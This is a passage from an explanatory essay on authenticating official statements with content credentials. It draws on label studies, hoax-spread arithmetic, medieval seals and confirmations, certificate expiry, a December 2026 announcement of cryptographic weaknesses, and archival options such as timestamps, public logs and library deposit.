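| Full account | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The full account raised trust in all three countries, with slightly larger gains for less trusted sources. The logo alone did not raise trust in the United States. An average change of half a point is noticeable, but the labels accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in each person's ratings.

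None of the pictures was fake, so the experiment could not test whether people became better at telling real pictures from fake ones. The same label under a fake picture might have raised trust just as much. The labels were also large and always visible, and Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that this probably amplified the labels' effect. News organisations have preferred smaller labels.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) did measure accuracy, but with a different kind of label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge news posts as true or false. True and false claims each appeared with AI-made pictures in some posts and photographs in others. One group saw no labels, one saw "AI-Generated" on all the AI-made pictures, and one saw the label applied with some mistakes.

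The labels helped a little with false claims that had AI-made pictures. People rejected 84.9 per cent of those with a label and 82.1 per cent of those without one. But people in the labelled groups also believed fewer true claims with AI-made pictures and more false claims with real photographs. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut to judge whether a claim was true, even when some labels were wrong.

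The study combined these effects in a score called sensitivity, which measures how much more readily people accept true claims than false ones. A score of zero means they can't tell the difference. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At the participants' typical level of caution, people would accept roughly 41 of 100 true claims and 24 of 100 false ones without labels, and 40 and 25 with them. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels clearly failed to produce the improvement their supporters would expect.

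An "AI-Generated" label describes how content was made, while a ministry's signature identifies who issued it, so the numbers for labels do not apply to signatures. People may still treat both as signs of whether the content is true. A resident who does so could believe a ministry's mistaken statement more firmly because it has a credential, or dismiss a genuine boil-water video because it has an AI label.

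### The British trial

The British government's trial depends on people checking for themselves. Government Communications tells the public, journalists and fact-checkers that they can "instantly" check content with free tools. A resident who sees a statement on a phone has to know that it might have a credential, save the file, find the tool, upload the file and understand the result, though the tool's own check may be instant. If half the people gave up at each of those five steps, about three in a hundred would finish. The real share could be much lower, since the first step requires people to have heard of the technology.

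In its display guidance, C2PA recommends a gentler approach with four levels: a small mark showing that a credential exists, a summary, a detailed account, and a standalone tool for forensic investigation. The British notice mentions only separate tools, which are closest to the fourth level. Such tools suit a fact-checker with a disputed file better than a resident deciding whether to boil water. Young and colleagues want research on tools that display credentials where people already are, such as in a social media feed.

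Many people may not click even once to check a source. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) tested how 394 Americans used the sources listed under answers from a conversational search engine. Most did not open any. The average ranged from 0.85 clicks, when people had to expand the list, to 0.32, when they could preview a source by pointing at it. People who could see a summary evidently felt less need to click. The participants were in a paid study about answers to debatable questions, so readers of an official notice might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that the ministry's name has to be visible without a click.

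The trial could produce better evidence at little cost. The government could show a credential icon to a random half of visitors to a page and count how many open it. It could then ask volunteers from both groups to sort genuine statements from imitations, including some with a valid signature in the wrong name. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes a similar test, which follows one item from its creation to a disputed decision and gives each reviewer only the evidence they would normally have. Such a test would measure whether people made better decisions, which matters more than whether the credential survived or users liked it.

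### Whether a few checkers are enough

Seals and content credentials can work even if most people never check them. Few shoppers test a shop's scales, but an inspector can do it for them. Journalists, fact-checkers and other officials could check official statements for the public, which may be why the British notice names the first two. The argument is stronger for digital files than it was for parchment. The letter to Antivari had one recipient, and when he failed to check it, nobody else could. A false video may reach thousands of people, and any of them can check it and warn others.

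In this example, which uses invented numbers, the health ministry appears to say in a hoax video that the tap water is safe. The video reaches 100 people in the first 15 minutes, and the total doubles every 15 minutes after that. One viewer in a thousand looks for the statement on the ministry's website. The last column assumes that people decide independently and check as soon as they see the video.

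| Time since posting | People who have seen it | Chance that at least one has checked |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100 | 10% |
| 1 hour | 800 | 55% |
| 1½ hours | 3,200 | 96% |
| 2 hours | 12,800 | over 99.9% |

Although only one person in a thousand checks, somebody will almost certainly discover the hoax within two hours. By then 12,800 people have seen the video, and some of them have drunk the water. The person who discovers the hoax still has to persuade a newsroom or the ministry, and the correction has to reach the people who saw the video. Meanwhile, the number of viewers doubles every 15 minutes.

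In 2023, an AI-made picture of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated as breaking news, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that it caused a dip in the stock market. Traders who sold because of the picture lost money before a fact-check could help them. Feng and colleagues point out that false media often spread much faster than human fact-checkers can flag them.

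Credentials would have done little to expose the Pentagon picture, since most genuine news pictures also lacked them. They would have been more useful for the Defense Department's denial, because a newsroom that received a signed version could have confirmed its origin in about a minute and broadcast it without waiting to reach someone by phone.

Newsrooms are also better placed than their audiences to use credentials. Kodera (2026), in a Japanese article on AI disinformation and C2PA, reports that more of the photographs reaching broadcasters now carry credentials and that the system has begun to work in practice. Japanese stations cannot yet send viewers the credentials in the broadcast signal. Kodera also observes that people once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that the main task now is to sign genuine material.

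A few checkers can therefore protect everyone else better when people have more time before they must act. A forged regulation or land record usually does its harm over weeks, so a lawyer or an opponent has time to examine it, as the canons of Milan did. A forged evacuation order or market announcement can do its harm within minutes, so the ministry needs either software that checks statements before the audience sees them or a channel that a hoaxer cannot easily enter. A platform could, for example, hold back a video presented as the ministry's but posted by an unknown account until it has compared the video with the ministry's site.

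### Trust in the mark itself

A mark may influence people who do not check it. In the experiment with 6,114 people, the logo alone made a picture's origin seem clearer, although it gave almost no information about that origin. The researchers made up some details in the fuller labels because the real ones were not public, and they used standard placeholder text to describe edits. Participants could not check any of this, but their trust rose in response to a picture of a label, which a hoaxer could also make.

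The browser padlock had the same weakness, because it showed only that a connection was encrypted, and criminals could encrypt their sites too. In June 2019 the FBI warned people not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon. GPO's printed Seal of Authenticity, which stays on the page after the digital signature is lost, could mislead readers in a similar way.

Promotion can make this worse. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that publicity and statements by C2PA's supporters have sometimes overstated what it delivers, and that policymakers and the public may trust its signals more than they should. A government that announces credentials as a way to spot the truth would encourage the mistake that Feng's participants made. It should tell people that the credential shows who issued a statement, and put the issuer's name ahead of the logo so that people can compare the name with what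 they expected.

The opposite danger is that people disbelieve genuine statements that lack a mark. Studies of warning labels give some reason to expect this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that when some posts carry a warning, people tend to assume the others have passed a check. Credentials mark the genuine items instead, so people might assume that an unmarked item has failed, though the warning studies did not test this inference. Feng's results are closer to this case, because people distrusted honest pictures whose credentials were incomplete or invalid.

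The harm would fall unevenly, because a large ministry has the resources to sign everything, while a small town's flood warning may come from a clerk with a telephone. Before the national government teaches people to expect a credential on every official statement, it should make sure that the clerk can add one.

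## Keeping old statements verifiable

A resident who sees a warning to boil water needs to check it within minutes, but a court or an auditor may need to check the same warning years later. By then the ministry that issued it may have changed its software, signing keys and name. Golaszewski and colleagues cite US laws that require organisations to keep election records for 22 months, financial records for 25 months and political advertisements for two years. An organisation can comply with these laws even if the credential on a record has stopped working, but it may then be unable to use the credential as evidence in a dispute that starts late in the retention period.

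### Expired certificates

An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot had a valid credential in January 2025. A year later, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool and Adobe's Inspect both failed to validate it, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues use this example to show how credentials expire, and report that some signed files have become unverifiable within months, partly because of expired certificates.

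C2PA states in its security document that manifests can be validated indefinitely, even if the signer's certificate later expires or is revoked, but this is true only if the manifest has a trusted timestamp. Suppose an election office signs its results on 10 November 2026 with a one-year certificate and adds no timestamp. Once the certificate expires, validators will reject the signature, because somebody might have found the old key and used it after the expiry date. The office still has to keep the file for about ten months after that date.

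Timestamps are optional, and the published summary of the analysis does not show whether the Arizona image had one. If it had none, the validators followed C2PA's rules, and the mistake was to sign an official picture without one. Otherwise, the validators should probably have accepted the picture. An office should therefore keep a list of expiry dates, add any missing timestamps before those dates, and regularly test some of its older files.

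A timestamp does not guarantee that a statement will stay verifiable indefinitely. The timestamp is itself a signature, so validators must keep trusting the authority that made it and the method that authority used.

### Seal bags, registers and confirmations

A wax impression did not expire, and it remained good evidence after the king who owned the matrix had died. The risk was physical damage, since wax crumbled and cords broke. Some owners covered the wax with a bag of cloth, parchment or leather. According to *Medieval Seal Bags Unravelled*, by Jasperse, Pereira-Pardo and colleagues, these bags were probably meant to protect the seals, though the most luxurious may also have marked out important documents. Some bags were added soon after sealing, and others centuries later.

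One such bag, of red and white silk padded with yellow felt, covers Henry III's seal on a charter of February 1229 for Lewisham Priory in Kent. The priory had an older charter in the name of Henry I, but its seal had been torn off while the charter was before the barons of the Exchequer, the king's financial officials. Henry III blamed misfortune and careless handling. He declared that his treasurer and the other barons had seen the charter undamaged before the accident, and he confirmed it under his own seal. The new seal could replace the old one because reliable witnesses had seen the old one attached. Jasperse and colleagues suggest that the accident may explain the padding in the bag.

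Owners also asked for confirmations when nothing was broken, especially from a new ruler. Henry III became king at nine and took full power in January 1227. The next month Holy Trinity Priory in London obtained his confirmation of grants by earlier kings and other donors. The priory then had a recent seal that any royal official could recognise, and the reigning king's word that the grants still held.

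If a seal was missing, a chancery could also look for the text in its register of outgoing letters. This worked only if the register survived and whoever doubted the letter could get an answer from the register's keepers. Most papal registers from before Innocent III have disappeared. Poole notes that outsiders could rarely use the papal archives until Leo XIII opened them in 1881.

A confirmation could give a forgery a genuine seal. When Innocent III accepted Evesham Abbey's two forged privileges, he had a confirmation drawn up that recited both. Anyone who later questioned the abbey's rights had to argue against a real papal letter. Poole thinks Innocent had no means of judging a document supposedly five hundred years old. The new seal was good evidence that the pope had accepted the privileges, but it added no evidence that they were genuine.

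### The Nonantula copy

At Lewisham only the seal was missing, but sometimes part of the text was lost too. In 1213 Innocent III issued a copy of three damaged privileges for the abbey of Nonantula in northern Italy. His clerks filled gaps in the text and wrote the restored words in a distinct script. Poole discusses this practice under the name *litterae tonsae*, literally "clipped letters".

Suppose the only surviving sheet of the harbour office's statement reads "The port is", followed by a hole. A clerk who knows the office's usual wording infers that the missing word was "open". If he writes the whole sentence in the same script and seals it, later readers will assume that he saw all four words, because the new seal authenticates the whole copy. If he writes "open" in a different script, they can see that he read the first three words and inferred the last. If another copy turns up that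 says "shut", they will know which word to doubt.

A hard binding cannot make this distinction, because losing even one letter makes it fail for the whole file. An archive that repairs the file has to issue a new credential that describes the repair. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), draft recommendations from a group of US federal agencies and their partners, classifies an old recording as "AI-modified" if an AI tool reconstructs missing sound in it, and recommends that the archive record which tool it used and whether a person reviewed the work. The draft also recommends that institutions decide whether provenance information should describe a whole file or only part of it. An archive could therefore mark the few seconds it restored in a minister's speech, much as Innocent's clerks marked their words.

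### When a signature method weakens

A weakness in the signature method endangers every key of that type at once, whereas a stolen key endangers only one signer's statements. Anyone can work out the secret behind the harbour office's toy key. If somebody learned to do the same for full-sized keys, they could sign as the office without access to its computers, and a hardware security module would not stop them.

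Revoking the old key would not help if the office replaced it with another of the same type. The certificate and timestamp authorities might use the same method, so a forger could also forge certificates and timestamps, making a statement written in 2035 appear to date from 2026. Signatures would then no longer distinguish genuine statements from forgeries. Seals had no closely equivalent weakness, since a forger who had copied one matrix still had to copy the next one separately.

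An archive can protect old statements if it acts before anyone breaks the method used to sign them. Suppose a ministry signs a statement in 2026 using an old method. In 2028 an archive adds a timestamp that uses a newer method and covers both the file and its signature. Somebody breaks the old method in 2032. A reader in 2035 can rely on the 2028 timestamp instead of anything that depends on the old method. The timestamp shows that the signature existed four years before anyone could have forged it. If the archive had waited until 2033, its timestamp would have been genuine but would have proved much less, like Innocent's confirmation for Evesham, because the signature could already have been a forgery.

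The example assumes that everyone knows when the old method failed. But somebody may discover a weakness and keep it secret, so archives should not wait for a public announcement.

### The statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

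The companies did not name the algorithms or specify whether the weaknesses affect digital signatures, encryption or both. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

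The recommended remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has published standards for them. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, these methods rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The two companies had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but will do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the move. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued the same day by eight companies, supports the government's advice but sets no common deadline. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it and also take part in C2PA, but the statement does not mention Content Credentials.

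It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect C2PA signatures. C2PA's specification has allowed RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, neither of which is among NIST's post-quantum standards. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common size of RSA key, though the companies' own statement does not mention RSA. That would still leave open whether elliptic-curve signatures are affected. C2PA's security document recognises that attackers might target signature algorithms but treats quantum attacks as out of scope.

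C2PA keeps a list of the algorithms it supports, so it can add new ones without redesigning the manifest. The new signatures will be larger. A signature under ML-DSA, one of NIST's standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size hardly matters in a video, but it adds thousands of invisible characters to a credential in plain text.

The announcement gives a ministry no reason to withdraw its existing statements. It should find out which methods its signing software and its timestamp authority use, and when each will support a post-quantum one. It also needs to be able to switch methods again later. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) similarly treats the ability to change methods as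 a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

### What an archive can do

Libraries and archives have begun to prepare for some of these problems. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, issued a call to action on behalf of a group led by the Library of Congress. They want institutions to invest in research, work together, press technology companies to meet archives' needs, and share their results early, including failures. They do not recommend a particular tool, and they doubt that any single standard or institution can solve the problem. An archive that wants to keep an official statement verifiable has four main choices, which it can combine:

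| Choice | What a later reader can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-signing under a new key | A current institution vouches for the file | It may be vouching for a forgery |
| Independent timestamp | The file and its signature existed by a certain date | The timestamp's own method can weaken |
| Public log | The file's hash existed by a certain date, and outsiders can check | Somebody has to keep the log running |
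| Deposit with a library | A body outside the ministry has held this copy since a certain date | The library has to protect its copy and its records |

When a ministry re-signs an old statement, it should keep the original manifest as an ingredient, or readers will lose the earlier history. If the ministry no longer exists, a library can sign in its own name, as Henry III put his own seal on the confirmation of Henry I's grant. Libraries will often need to sign anyway, because converting old files to newer formats breaks the hard binding. Murray and Sternfeld suggest that a library could use a Content Credential to declare that a file is a copy made for readers and that the library has checked the file's integrity. The library should also keep the original file so that a specialist can still examine the ministry's own signature.

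A public log serves part of the purpose of a chancery's register, but people outside the office can consult it. From 2017 to 2019, a British project called ARCHANGEL, whose partners included the National Archives, tested such a log. The partners recorded hashes and archivists' notes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that several institutions hold so that none can quietly rewrite it. For video, they used a fingerprint that could reveal tampering even in a re-encoded file, which a hard binding cannot do. The trial could handle only 256 minutes of audiovisual material. Murray and Sternfeld conclude that the approach is technically feasible but needs several cooperating institutions, preferably far apart, each with the staff to maintain its part of the system. A log entry does not show who issued a statement, so verifiers still need the ministry's signature.

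Depositing statements with a library or archive depends least on any one technology. Lewisham Priory lost its property in 1415 and Holy Trinity closed in the 1530s, but both charters survive because the government kept them. They spent about three centuries with thousands of other deeds in the Chapter House at Westminster Abbey and are now in the National Archives. A ministry can send a library each important statement on the day of publication. The library should validate the credential on arrival and save a timestamped record of the result. It could then attest to what it had checked, like the Exchequer officials who had seen the Lewisham seal before it came off. If a library had done this with the Arizona picture in January 2025, it could have shown a year later that the credential had once been valid.

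All this costs money, and many libraries are already short of staff. Murray and Sternfeld warn that institutions may lose control over verification if they leave the work to outside suppliers without understanding it. FADGI recommends regular tests, a procedure for expired or inconclusive results, and a plan for moving the data if a method or an outside trust service fails. It also advises institutions to decide in advance which record is authoritative if two versions conflict.

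An archive with a small budget can start with deposit and timestamps, which need less upkeep than a shared log. It can prioritize laws, orders and election results, since people are likely to dispute these long after publication. It should renew the timestamps on these records with a post-quantum method as soon as a reliable service offers one.
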